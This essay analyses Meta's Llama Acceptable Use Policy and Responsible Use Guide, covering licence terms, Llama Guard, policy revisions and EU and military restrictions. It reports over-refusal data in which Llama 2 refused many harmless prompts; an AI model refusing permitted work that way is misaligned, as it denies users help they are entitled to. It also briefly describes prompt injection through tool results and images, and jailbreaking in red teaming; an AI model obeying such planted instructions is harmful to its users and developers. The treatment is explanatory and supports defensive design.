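# Meta's Llama Responsible Use Guide and Acceptable Use Policy as Behavior Specification

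## The two documents and what the use policy forbids

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, which write text and computer code and answer questions by repeatedly predicting the next word. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine each prediction. Many AI companies keep their weights private, and customers use the model through a website or a paid programming interface. Llama has open weights, so people who accept Meta's terms can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. They usually alter it by fine-tuning, which changes the model's behavior through further training on new data.

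Since July 2023, Meta has released Llama with two documents. The Acceptable Use Policy lists what licensees agree not to do with the model or allow others to do. The Responsible Use Guide gives advice to developers who build products with Llama. Neither document specifies how Llama should answer a particular question, and much of that decision falls to these developers.

### From research access to commercial release

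The first Llama came with much tighter terms. In *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), Meta offered the model in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, under a noncommercial research license. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Meta gave preventing misuse as one reason for these terms.

Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA held for about a week. According to Tech Brew's *Meta is taking a different approach to the AI race* (2023), someone leaked the model on the message board 4chan. In a June 2023 letter, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that the full model had appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days of the announcement. They also complained that little restrained its answers. When asked to write a note posing as someone's son who needed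 money to get out of trouble, OpenAI's ChatGPT refused, while LLaMA wrote the note.

With Llama 2, Meta largely replaced its limit on who could have the weights with a limit on what people could do with them. Meta (2023) announced on 18 July that the new model was free for research and commercial use. It argued that open release would let businesses and researchers build things they could not afford to build alone, and that many outside developers would find and fix faults quickly. It also noted that researchers had sent more than 100,000 requests for access to the first Llama. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later gave investors a more commercial account. In remarks that appear in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Meta Open-Sources Its AI*, he said that open release improves Meta's models and takes little away from its products, since other open models would exist anyway.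 The Decoder's *How Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg plans to make money from open-source AI* describes the plan as shared infrastructure with proprietary products on top. It is harder to establish how far the leak forced the change. Tech Brew's coverage described Meta as having arrived at its position more or less by chance, and Meta's announcement does not mention the leak.

"Open weights" is a safer description of Llama than "open source", the term Meta uses. Open-source software by definition carries no restrictions on use, as Klyman (2024) points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a survey of 30 developers' policies. Llama 2 carries dozens of restrictions, and companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when it was released need separate permission from Meta to use it.

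### Whom each document addresses

A behavior specification is a written statement of how a model should respond, which people use to train, steer or judge the model. One early form was the "constitution", a set of principles a model uses to criticize and revise its own answers; *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) credits the idea to a 2022 paper on Constitutional AI. OpenAI's Model Spec is a more detailed example. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) illustrates it with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer sets out a plan, while the non-compliant answer opens with ethical questions that the user should consider first.

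Klyman distinguishes an acceptable use policy, which applies to users' behavior, from a "model behavior policy", which applies to the model's behavior. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which grades developers on what they disclose, defines a model behavior policy as a policy on what the model can and cannot do. OpenAI has both, with usage policies for people and a separate Model Spec for the model. Open models usually come with two further documents, and the four are easy to confuse.

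| Document | Whom it addresses | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior specification | The model, by way of the people who train and judge it | How the model should respond | No user; the developer sets itself a target |
| Acceptable use policy | The licensee | Uses the licensee may not make or allow | The licensee, by contract |
| Developer guide | The builder of a product | Recommended practice in development | Nobody |
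| Model card | Any reader who wants to know about the model | Training, test results, intended and out-of-scope uses | Nobody |

The "addresses" column needs qualifying because OpenAI names humans as the primary audience for its specification, even though the specification describes the model. OpenAI's reason is that employees, users and policymakers have to be able to read and debate the rules.

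Non-English use shows how much the last column matters. The Llama 2 model card, printed in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), lists use in languages other than English as out of scope. The policy contains no such item, so a developer who builds a Portuguese chatbot on Llama 2 ignores a warning in the model card but breaks no term of the policy.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their own developers' behavior specifications. They used three documents that they believed qualified, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none from Meta. They also tested two Llama models, but against the other companies' documents.

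Meta did write rules of this kind for its own training. Touvron and colleagues report that the annotators who wrote sample answers for Llama 2-Chat, the dialogue version of the model, followed guidelines for safe and helpful replies. The model should first address any immediate safety concern, then explain the risks to the user, and finally add further information if possible. The guidelines covered three broad areas of risk: crime, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine. Klyman observes that these areas correspond to prohibitions in the use policy. However, the published account is a summary in a research paper, and licensees have no duty to preserve the behavior it describes.

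### How the license takes in the policy

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* is the contract between Meta and anyone who licenses the model. A person accepts it by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the Llama materials. The licensee can be an individual or the employer for whom the individual acts. Clause 1(b)(iv) requires the licensee to comply with applicable law and adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy, "which is hereby incorporated by reference into this Agreement".

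Because the license incorporates the policy, a breach of the policy is also a breach of the license. Meta may then terminate the license, and the licensee must delete the model and stop using it, though Meta may be unable to enforce this on a computer it doesn't control. Anyone who redistributes the model must include a copy of the license, so the policy is supposed to reach later recipients too. The license does not mention the Responsible Use Guide. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same incorporation clause.

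### The four headings

Every prohibition in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* completes a sentence that begins "You agree you will not use, or allow others to use, Llama 2 to". Klyman counted 44 distinct prohibited uses, which tied Meta with Stability AI for the most among developers of open models. The average for that group was 24.5, while Anthropic, whose models are closed, had 69.

The policy's longest category of prohibitions covers violations of the law or of others' rights. It bans illegal activity and content, including violence, terrorism, child exploitation, human trafficking, sexual solicitation and any other crime. It also bans harassment, as well as discrimination in employment, credit, housing and other essential services. Licensees may not practice a profession without a license, handle sensitive personal information without legally required consents, infringe third parties'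 rights or create malicious code. They also violate the policy if they fail to report child sexual abuse material or to apply legally required age checks.

Many of these items refer to the law, so what they prohibit varies by country. The policy often has no rule where the law has none. The clearest example is sexual content, since the policy prohibits solicitation, sexual violence and the illegal supply of obscene material to minors but has no general ban. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, an April 2024 post that was an earlier version of the survey, Klyman inferred that a developer who fine-tunes Llama 2 into a sexual chatbot may not be violating the policy. The policy also doesn't prohibit political campaigning, although nine of the 30 developers do. The malware item, however, has no exception for security researchers who write malicious code to test a defense.

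The heading on death and bodily harm covers much more than illegal activity. It lists military and nuclear applications, espionage, guns, illegal drugs and controlled substances, the operation of critical infrastructure and heavy machinery, self-harm, and content meant to incite violence. Much of this work may be lawful when an army or a power company does it. The broad wording also creates trouble for well-meant projects. The heading covers activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", including any use of Llama 2 "related to" the listed subjects. A charity that uses the model to help people who self-harm is using it in relation to self-harm, even though it aims to reduce the risk. Klyman thought that policies of this type would shut out organizations engaged in harm reduction. The charity could fairly argue from the wording that it does not promote or facilitate anything dangerous,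 but the text leaves unclear whether its use is allowed.

Under the heading on deception, the licensee promises not to intentionally deceive or mislead others. The examples are fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonating someone without consent, fake reviews and other false engagement, and presenting Llama's output as human work.

The last heading is a single line forbidding the licensee to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers of your AI system". It is aimed at ordinary product builders rather than people who misuse the model, so a company with innocent aims can violate it by not telling users about a danger it knows of. Meta doesn't specify what counts as a danger or how prominent the disclosure has to be.

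All four headings govern what "you" do or allow, and none governs how the model should answer. The policy can therefore permit a use that Meta trained the model to discourage. In a sample answer from the paper by Touvron and colleagues, a user asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, and the model declines and suggests constructive feedback instead. Yet the policy would seem to permit this use, since a person who has the model insult them at their own request is hardly engaged in harassment. OpenAI's account of the Model Spec discusses the same request and says the model should generally deliver the roast. Both companies chose how their models should respond, but a list of prohibited uses doesn't record that kind of choice.

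The model's behavior can also change without changing what the policy forbids. Touvron and colleagues show an early version of the chat model writing a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars, and a later version refusing. A licensee who wants to defraud someone breaks the policy with either version. The Llama 2 policy also has no item against training such refusals out of the model.

### Hard cases

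Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page for developers defines some of the policy's terms. The license does not incorporate the FAQ, so these definitions are evidence of how Meta interprets the policy, but they are not part of the contract.

The FAQ defines critical infrastructure as infrastructure that governments consider essential for the functioning of society and the economy, including highways, bridges, tunnels and utilities. In Meta's example, an electric company that manages the grid for the City of Burlington is considering Llama to assist in that work, which the policy prohibits. According to another answer, companies officially designated as operators of critical infrastructure, for instance under Germany's BSI Act, may use Llama for anything unrelated to operating the infrastructure, but no certification entitles them to use it in the operation itself. The prohibition therefore depends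 on the use rather than the user, so a grid company can presumably draft job advertisements with Llama, though it cannot use it to balance the load.

Much of a grid company's work lies between those two, such as forecasting tomorrow's demand, scheduling repair crews and summarizing fault reports for the engineer on duty. The Burlington company wanted Llama only to assist in management, so keeping a human at the controls probably does not exempt a use from the ban. Neither the policy nor the FAQ specifies whether a forecast that feeds into tomorrow's decisions counts as "operation," so the developer has to judge.

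Meta's FAQ defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information, or information presented so as to suggest a false conclusion, that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive". The words "or does" remove the need for intent, but the policy lists disinformation under a heading about intentional deception. If a travel site published a Llama-written page with the wrong visa rules in good faith and readers relied on it, the page would be disinformation under the FAQ's definition but a mistake under the policy's heading. The heading is the contractual text, which favors the travel site, but a cautious lawyer would still consider the FAQ.

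The ban on the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession" is relevant to medical question-answering products. Klyman groups this clause with other companies' restrictions on professional advice, but its wording is narrower, since it forbids practice without a license and does not forbid medical information as such. A hospital whose physicians review every draft answer appears to comply. An app that diagnoses individual patients without a clinician is about as close to the prohibited conduct as software can get. A site that explains in general terms what a drug does falls somewhere in between, depending on how local law defines medical practice.

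The medical developer must also disclose known dangers. Touvron and colleagues list non-factual output, "such as unqualified advice", among the limitations of Llama 2-Chat, so a developer can hardly claim that the danger was unknown. The developer clearly owes users some disclosure, but the policy doesn't specify whether the product should name a likely diagnosis, quote a dose or send the user to an emergency room. A behavior specification covers such details, but sometimes gets them wrong. OpenAI's statement on imminent harm calls for a disclaimer and generic advice, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI judges in their test applied it so literally that they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR.

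The item relevant to ghostwriting prohibits "representing that the use of Llama 2 or outputs are human-generated". A company violates it if its chatbot tells customers they are talking to a person, and so does a writer who assures a client that no AI was used on the manuscript. Ordinary ghostwriting involves no such statement. When an executive gives a speech that Llama drafted, under the executive's own name, and nobody asks who wrote it, it is less clear whether the byline represents the words as human-generated. Audiences have long accepted that speakers use speechwriters, which suggests that putting a name on a speech means taking responsibility for it, not claiming to have written each sentence. On a student's essay or a personal memoir, a byline more strongly implies that the named person wrote the words. The policy imposes no general duty to label machine-written text, and the item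 appears under the heading on intentional deception, so silence alone probably doesn't breach it, though a byline chosen to make readers believe in a human author might.

Meta invites researchers, government agencies and other organizations to send a detailed request for uses that the policy prohibits or leaves unclear, and it considers these requests case by case.

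## The Responsible Use Guide and who decides how the model behaves

A developer that complies with the whole policy may still have to decide what its product says. Suppose a company uses Llama 2 to build a homework helper for twelve-year-olds, and a pupil writing a school report asks how drug overdoses kill people. The policy prohibits helping anyone abuse drugs or harm themselves, but it does not specify whether the helper should explain the mechanism or send the pupil to a teacher.

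Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) describes how a company using Llama could decide how the model should behave and build that decision into its product. Meta divides the work into four stages: determine the use case, fine-tune the model, add safeguards for inputs and outputs, and give users ways to report problems.

### Writing the content policy

Meta leaves the choice of use case to the developer. It recommends an internal risk assessment, which might draw on interviews with likely users or a study of similar products. For the homework helper, the assessment should reveal that some of the children who ask about overdoses will not be writing a report. The company could limit the helper to mathematics. If it wants the helper to cover health education, it needs rules for the subject.

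Meta calls such rules a content policy, meaning the developer's own statement of what its product may and may not produce. The guide names things to consider, including the audience's age and the law in each region, but Meta supplies no policy. The later stages all depend on this one, since the content policy determines what training data the developer needs, how annotators label it and what the filters block. It is the closest thing to a behavior specification in the whole process, and the developer writes it. The homework company might settle on something like this:

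| The helper may | The helper may not |
|---|---|
| Explain how opioids slow breathing and why that can kill | State an amount that would kill |
| Describe the signs of an overdose and when to call an ambulance | Explain how to obtain a drug or hide its use |
| Give published figures on overdose deaths | Compare drugs by how quickly or painlessly they kill |
| Offer a crisis line if the pupil hints at personal distress | Refuse merely because a question mentions drugs |

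Another company could require a teacher's approval for the whole subject, and that would fit Meta's advice equally well.

Models and filters will misapply any such rules, blocking some acceptable requests and allowing some prohibited ones. The Llama 3 edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) added a discussion of the resulting trade-off between helpfulness and alignment, which here means compliance with the content policy. In Meta's example, the policy prohibits assisting scams and a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates. The guide describes refusal as arguably the most aligned response and a complete explanation as arguably the most helpful, and it tells developers to use their discretion. The example is not very good, because explaining a Ponzi scheme doesn't assist a scam and a carefully worded policy would allow it.

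Meta leaves the company to choose how strict its filter should be. Suppose the homework helper receives 1,000 innocent questions about drugs and 10 that seek a fatal dose. A strict filter might stop nine of the dangerous questions but also block 50 innocent ones. A looser filter might block only 10 innocent questions but stop only six dangerous ones.

### Training and testing

Meta recommends training data that represents the product's users, in this case questions worded and misspelled the way children write them. It advises against deleting all harmful material, because a model trained without any may fail to recognize it later. It also warns that annotators' opinions can bias the result. The company chooses the annotators and sets their instructions.

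Meta then describes several training methods but leaves the developer to decide what counts as a good answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank several answers to the same question according to the content policy. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjusts Llama so that its answers score higher. For the overdose question, annotators using the table above would rank a clear account of how breathing fails over a flat refusal, and would put an answer that lists fatal doses last. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model also ranks answers using the written guidelines.

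Developers can evaluate the model with public benchmarks, human raters or another language model as a rater. Meta also recommends red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers, and says the team should be diverse and include subject experts. The homework company might recruit a school nurse and have testers ask how many pills would kill someone, claiming "it's for my report." Meta sets no passing score and advises developers to keep gathering data and retraining until they are satisfied with the results.

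### Filters, Llama Guard and reporting

Because Meta expects trained safeguards to fail sometimes, it also recommends system-level safeguards around the model. The simplest is a blocklist of forbidden phrases, but banning the word "overdose" would also block the school report. Meta acknowledges this problem, noting that sexually suggestive terms can also have medical uses. It considers classifiers, which judge the meaning of a text, more effective but harder to build. In July 2023 it pointed developers mainly to other organizations' filters, such as those on Microsoft's Azure service.

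Meta released a classifier of its own that December, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe. Llama Guard is itself a language model, a version of the smallest Llama 2 with further training. Each time it runs, it receives four things:

- a list of hazard categories, with a plain description of what is safe and unsafe in each;
- an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's reply;
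- the conversation;
- the required format of the verdict.

Llama Guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The probability of that first word also serves as a score, so a developer can set a stricter or looser cutoff. Software can therefore check every message against a written policy.

The original six categories cover violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The controlled substances category covers statements that encourage people to illegally make, transfer or consume drugs, or could help them do so, so an account of how opioids stop breathing should be allowed. The self-harm category is stricter. If someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that does not link to suitable health resources counts as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". This is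 a rule about how a model should respond, although Inan and colleagues offer their categories only as a sample.

A developer can edit the categories by rewriting their descriptions, without retraining Llama Guard. The developer can adapt it further by adding two to four examples for each category or by fine-tuning it. Inan and colleagues trained the classifier to follow such edits by including some examples in which they removed the violated category from the list and changed the correct label to "safe". The homework company could therefore turn its own table into a category. *AEGIS* (2024), a content moderation paper by an outside team, contains such a policy, which forbids erotic conversation but permits sexual education.

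The company would have to check the defaults too. Llama Guard 3, a later version, has 14 categories. *DIESEL* (2024) lists one of them as specialized medical advice, which might catch instructions for first aid after an overdose. The first version's training data were also uneven. Of its 13,997 labeled prompts, 3,915 concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned self-harm, arguably the category that matters most in a product for children. Even when a label is correct, the homework company must decide whether "unsafe" triggers a fixed message or an alert to a teacher.

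In the last stage, Meta recommends feedback buttons, space for written comments and manual review of a sample of answers. It also says developers should consider how to tell users about the system's limitations and should never imply that it is human. Meta does not say how quickly anyone should act on a report. A twelve-year-old may not realize that an answer is dangerous, so the homework company would be unwise to rely on pupils' reports.

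### The argument for leaving the decision to developers

Meta wrote in 2024 that its approach "puts the developer in the driver seat". It never sets out the case as a formal argument, but the guide supports this reconstruction:

1. The right behavior depends on a product's use, its audience and the local law.
2. The developer knows these things and Meta does not.
3. The developer has the tools to act on that knowledge.
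4. The developer has reason to use them.

Therefore the developer should decide how the product behaves.

How a model should behave often depends on context. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), a blog post from the American think tank, points out that descriptions of body parts belong in a medical chatbot but not in one for a human resources department. A tutor for student nurses has to state which doses are toxic, while a homework helper should not. But some answers hardly vary, since no legitimate product needs to coach a suicidal user in a method. Context therefore justifies delegating many decisions, but a fixed minimum can still apply everywhere.

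Meta is also right that it knows less about the audience, because it cannot see conversations on other companies' machines. But good behavior also depends on the model's weaknesses, which Meta knows better because it chose the training data and ran the early tests. Its research paper and model card include only part of what it learned.

New America's criticism applies mostly to the claim about tools. It found that Meta places "a huge amount of trust" in downstream developers, and that even well-meaning ones may struggle. It called the guide "somewhat frustratingly inspecific" and asked for hypothetical use cases and better pointers to technical documentation. It also objected that Meta spends only a paragraph on the choice of use case, since a narrow use can be one of the best protections. A chatbot that only answers questions about colleges can reject everything else, so its builders don't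 have to anticipate requests for chlorine gas recipes. A narrow use helps the homework company less, because the overdose question falls within its subject.

The best reply is that a guide for every product can't be very specific, and that Meta supplied the detail elsewhere. The August edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) had already added an addendum with use cases for Code Llama, a model for programming. Llama Guard followed five weeks after New America's post and gave developers a written policy to copy. Meta's *Developer use guide resources* later added 13 areas of harm from the industry group MLCommons, along with practical advice on instructing annotators, such as including plenty of examples and having two or three people review each item. New America itself concluded that Meta was asking a lot of developers, but not too much. The reply largely answers the complaint about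 tools, but it is less help to a small team facing the overdose question, because a list of harms doesn't show them how to weigh a child's education against the risk that an answer leads to a death.

The claim about motive is the weakest of the four. The homework company sells to schools and parents, and one terrible answer could ruin it. But a company that earns more the longer lonely people talk to its chatbot has a reason to write a loose content policy, and an anonymous developer may write none at all. The guide binds neither. The argument therefore works best for developers who answer to demanding customers or regulators. For other developers, much depends on how the model behaves before anyone adjusts it.

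### The defaults Meta trains in

Anyone who uses Llama 2-Chat unaltered gets the behavior that Meta chose in training. Touvron and colleagues trained the model against risks that included self-harm, eating disorders and unqualified medical advice, so the overdose question comes close to several of them. They also wrote answer templates for particular risks. The template for misinformation has the model refute the false claim, give evidence and then point to other sources.

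Context distillation, one of the researchers' methods, can train a cautious manner into the model's weights. They placed a text such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt and collected the safer answer. They then trained the model to give that answer without the text. Because the method sometimes produced vague replies full of generic concerns, a separate reward model checked whether the new answer was better.

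As Touvron and colleagues added safety data, the model refused more harmless requests. It wrongly refused only about 0.05% of their ordinary test set, but a much higher share of 210 prompts that merely sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied the problem from outside Meta, using 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. They tested the largest Llama 2 chat model with and without Meta's original system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, and labeled the answers by hand.

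| Model in 2023 | Refused fully | Refused partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Röttger and colleagues chose prompts likely to cause trouble, so these figures do not measure how often Llama 2 refused in everyday use, but they do matter for the homework helper. On requests for definitions, such as "What is LSD?", the model fully refused 40% with the system prompt and 4% without it. Meta dropped the prompt after such criticism. A developer could do the same by deleting a few lines, but the refusals that remained came from training and would take further training to change. Adding a safety prompt to a model from the company Mistral reduced its unsafe answers but made it refuse more harmless questions, which suggests that prompts are a rather imprecise way to carry out a content policy.

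These results describe a model from 2023. Meta's model card for Llama 3 described it as significantly less likely than Llama 2 to refuse harmless prompts. In 2025, Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% for Llama 3.3 to below 2% for Llama 4. Its newer Muse models still refuse some harmless prompts, and the safeguards around a model can add to these false refusals. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a false-refusal rate on harmless cybersecurity questions of 11% for the model alone and 30.3% for the default mode of the Meta AI assistant built on it. Meta still adjusts these defaults before release. The open-weight version received extra safety training, according to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

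### Specifications addressed to the model

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the kind of document that Meta leaves each developer to write. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A developer can change many defaults but cannot override the rules at the top. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude also lets businesses adjust behavior within limits that Anthropic sets. It relies more on explaining reasons than on listing rules. For example, it suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best for that whole group.

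That exercise suits the overdose question, which comes from curious pupils, worried friends and a few children in danger. If the homework company built on Claude and wrote no rules about drugs, Claude could still use the constitution to reach an answer. With Llama, the company would get whatever behavior Meta's training produced, without a published text to explain it. But it would have more control over Llama because it could retrain the model itself. A published specification doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Model Specs*, a short web tutorial, calls turning written rules into training the hard part, and the company would face the same difficulty with its table.

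Meta has since begun to write a specification too. In April 2026 it reported testing Muse Spark against an early internal version and said it planned to release a final one. The specification's order of priority resembles OpenAI's, with Meta's policies first, then developers' instructions, then users', and finally material such as web pages that the model reads during a task. Muse Spark scored 80.3% on IHEval, a test of whether models follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict.

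Meta had detailed rules for its own chatbots before that. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined acceptable chatbot answers for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's AI products. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and to make false statements about real people if they acknowledged that the statements were untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them.

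These standards did not apply to companies that build on Llama, but they are relevant to the argument for delegation. As the developer of its own products, Meta knew its audience, had every tool in the guide and had a reputation to protect, yet its legal, policy and engineering staff approved the rule about children. Meta changed the rule when outsiders read it. The guide recommends that developers tell users about a product's risks and limitations, but it does not ask them to publish their content policies.

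## How the documents changed from Llama 2 to the Muse models

Meta writes a new Acceptable Use Policy for each version of Llama, and developers have to follow the one that came with the model they use. The text barely changed in the first year. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* (April 2024) keeps the four headings of the Llama 2 policy and the prohibitions under them, and the *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* changes only the model's name. All the substantive changes came in September 2024, with the *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) repeats that text with the new model's name.

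| Policy | Added | Removed | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Nothing | Nothing | Model name |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Nothing | Nothing | Model name |
| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | Ban on circumventing safety measures; ban on interacting with tools designed for unlawful or harmful ends; references to US laws on biological and chemical weapons; limit on multimodal models in the European Union | Nothing | Item on personal information |
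| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Nothing | Nothing | Model name |

Meta did not make the same additions to its older policies. In August 2026, its developer site still showed the Llama 3 text without them. Companies that use Llama 3.2 have therefore promised not to interfere with the model's safety measures, but companies that stay on Llama 3.1 have not.

The license changed on a different schedule. Llama 2's license, which Oracle's *Licensing Information User Manual MySQL HeatWave 9.4.0 Commercial* reprints in part, forbade using the model or its output to improve any large language model outside the Llama 2 family. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, this restriction ended with Llama 3.1. Since then, a company may train its own model on synthetic data from Llama, but if it distributes that model, the name must begin with "Llama". Meta also requires products that contain Llama itself to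 include a copy of the license. The FAQ lists no such requirement for a model that was only trained on Llama's output, so the company apparently need not pass the use policy on to that model's users.

### What Llama 3.2 added

The most far-reaching addition forbids licensees to deliberately bypass or remove "usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to enable features that Meta has disabled. A developer could train the refusals out of the model without breaking any term of the Llama 2 policy. Doing so seems to breach the Llama 3.2 policy, at least if a trained refusal counts as a safety measure, a term Meta doesn't define.

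A broad reading would cause trouble for the company with the homework helper. Suppose it fine-tunes Llama 3.2 to explain what LSD is instead of refusing. It has intentionally removed a refusal, but it has also followed the guide's advice to adjust the model to its own content policy. The wording covers more than Meta presumably had in mind, which was people who strip out refusals wholesale or trick a model into helping with something the policy bans. It even seems to cover red teaming, since Meta's guide from the same month recommends that testers try to "jailbreak" the model, meaning to manipulate it past its safeguards, and the policy makes no exception for tests. Because only the policy is binding, a careful company has to trust that Meta won't enforce the wording literally.

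A new fifth heading forbids using Llama to interact with outside software, including other models, built to produce illegal content or carry out "unlawful or harmful conduct". It also forbids presenting the output of such software as associated with Meta or Llama. Llama 3.1 had introduced tool use only two months earlier, and an obvious target of the rule is a program in which Llama operates someone else's phishing software. However, the rule depends on the purpose of the outside software, not the licensee's purpose in using it. Read literally, it would also forbid a moderation company from having Llama label the output of a model built to write abuse so that websites can block it.

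The references to weapons law extend an item that already covered military and nuclear applications and anything subject to US arms export rules. Meta added materials and activities subject to the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which the policy dates to 1997 although Congress passed it in 1998. This probably changes little for someone who wants to make a weapon, since earlier versions already prohibited illegal weapons development and all other criminal activity. It may matter more to lawful industry, because the chemical weapons act also imposes reporting and inspections on factories that handle certain industrial chemicals. A manufacturer can therefore be subject to the act without doing anything wrong. It could best argue that the item doesn't prohibit drafting an inspection report because the item appears under a heading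 about risks of death or bodily harm, and drafting a report presents no such risk.

Meta's rewording of the personal information item is easier to explain. The earlier policies prohibited collecting or inferring health, demographic or other sensitive information without the "rights and consents" required by law. The new text adds identity to the examples and requires the licensee to have obtained "the right" under applicable law. Dropping "consents" doesn't necessarily weaken the rule, because where the law requires consent, a licensee who lacks it doesn't have the right. Identity became a more pressing concern with this release, which included the first Llama models that could interpret photographs. Meta uses nearly the same words in the September 2024 guide, where it tells developers to restrict images and queries that would reveal who someone is.

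### Multimodal models in the European Union

Llama 3.2's policy also has a paragraph about who may license the models rather than how they may be used. It withholds the license for multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies whose principal place of business is there. People who only use a product that includes such a model are exempt. The policy gives no reason, but Meta had told Axios in July 2024 that it would hold these models back from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable.

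The FAQ exempts many others. A software company based in Boston may build a product on a multimodal Llama model, employ developers in a Lyon office to write it, and sell it to customers in Lyon. It may do so even if it is a subsidiary of a European company, though its European affiliates can't take part in development or distribution. A rival company based in Lyon may not build on the model at all. An engineer who lives in Lyon and works for the Boston company can use the model at work but not for her own projects. Because Europeans may use products that others build with the model, the restriction does little to shield them from it and mainly burdens European developers.

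The restriction affected European developers more with Llama 4, although its wording stayed the same. In the Llama 3.2 release, it applied only to the two larger models, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, so European developers could still use the two small text models. All the Llama 4 models accept images, so the restriction barred those developers from using any of them.

### Editions of the guide

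The guide changed more often than the policy. Every revision kept its main advice, which was to choose a use case, write a content policy, train the model and add filters. Meta mostly added advice about new capabilities, but it also removed some material.

Meta opened the first edition of the Responsible Use Guide with a defense of open release and warned that safety work would otherwise depend on a few large companies. An edition from before July 2024 still began with a chapter titled "Open Innovation". In July 2024, Meta removed the chapter and opened the guide with an overview of Llama 3.1.

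The main addition in that edition was guidance on tool calls. When a user asks about tomorrow's weather, the model writes a request in a fixed format, the developer's software sends it to a weather service, and the model answers from the result. Meta warned that a tool can return text that manipulates the model, and that the model can send a malicious query to the tool. If the homework helper searches the web for a question about overdoses, for instance, a page in the results could contain hidden instructions to ignore the company's rules. Meta recommended using Prompt Guard, a classifier that detects attempts to manipulate the model, and checking any text from a tool with Llama Guard before it reaches the user. It made developers responsible for vetting the tools and for telling users when a tool had contributed to an answer.

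The July edition also moved the advice on code from an addendum into the main text and added a discussion of languages. Llama 3.1 supported eight languages but could produce text in others, which might give a false impression that Meta had tested its safety in them. The guide therefore recommended filters to block unsupported languages. It referred developers to the model card or the Acceptable Use Policy for the supported languages, but the Llama 3.1 policy doesn't mention languages.

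In September 2024, Meta added a caution to the guide that its new models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, would not suit every use. The intended uses were listed in the model card instead of the guide. Meta also added a section on images that made developers responsible for filters to stop users from uploading illegal pictures. In the same section, Meta warned that an attacker can write instructions inside an image or split a forbidden request between the picture and the text.

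In the September edition, Meta dropped the passage about putting the developer in the driver's seat and a promise that Llama would come with a default safety configuration that developers could customize. It also dropped an introductory list of safeguards, though later chapters still recommended most of them. Meta appears to have made these cuts as a routine and hasty replacement of one model's overview with another's, since the table of contents still listed an overview of Llama 3.1. The cuts did not take away any of the developer's discretion, as the same edition still told developers to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against alignment.

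With Llama 4 in April 2025, the guide became the Developer Use Guide. Meta's introductory web page, *Developer Use Guide*, lists new material on advanced reasoning and on agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out a series of actions. It lists no cuts and gives no reason for the new name. Meta's *Llama Protections*, a page about its safety tools, calls the guide "Developer Use Guide: AI Protections". There is little evidence that dropping the word "responsible" signals a retreat. The introductory page still describes its subject as building products "in a responsible manner", and Meta's accompanying resources still begin with the developer's use case and content policy. The new title describes the document more accurately, since its readers are developers and the rules on use are in the policy.

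### Military use by permission

Every policy from Llama 2 to Llama 4 prohibits uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military were building on Llama. Some of the announced uses were mundane, such as Oracle's work on summarizing aircraft maintenance documents, but Scale AI was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

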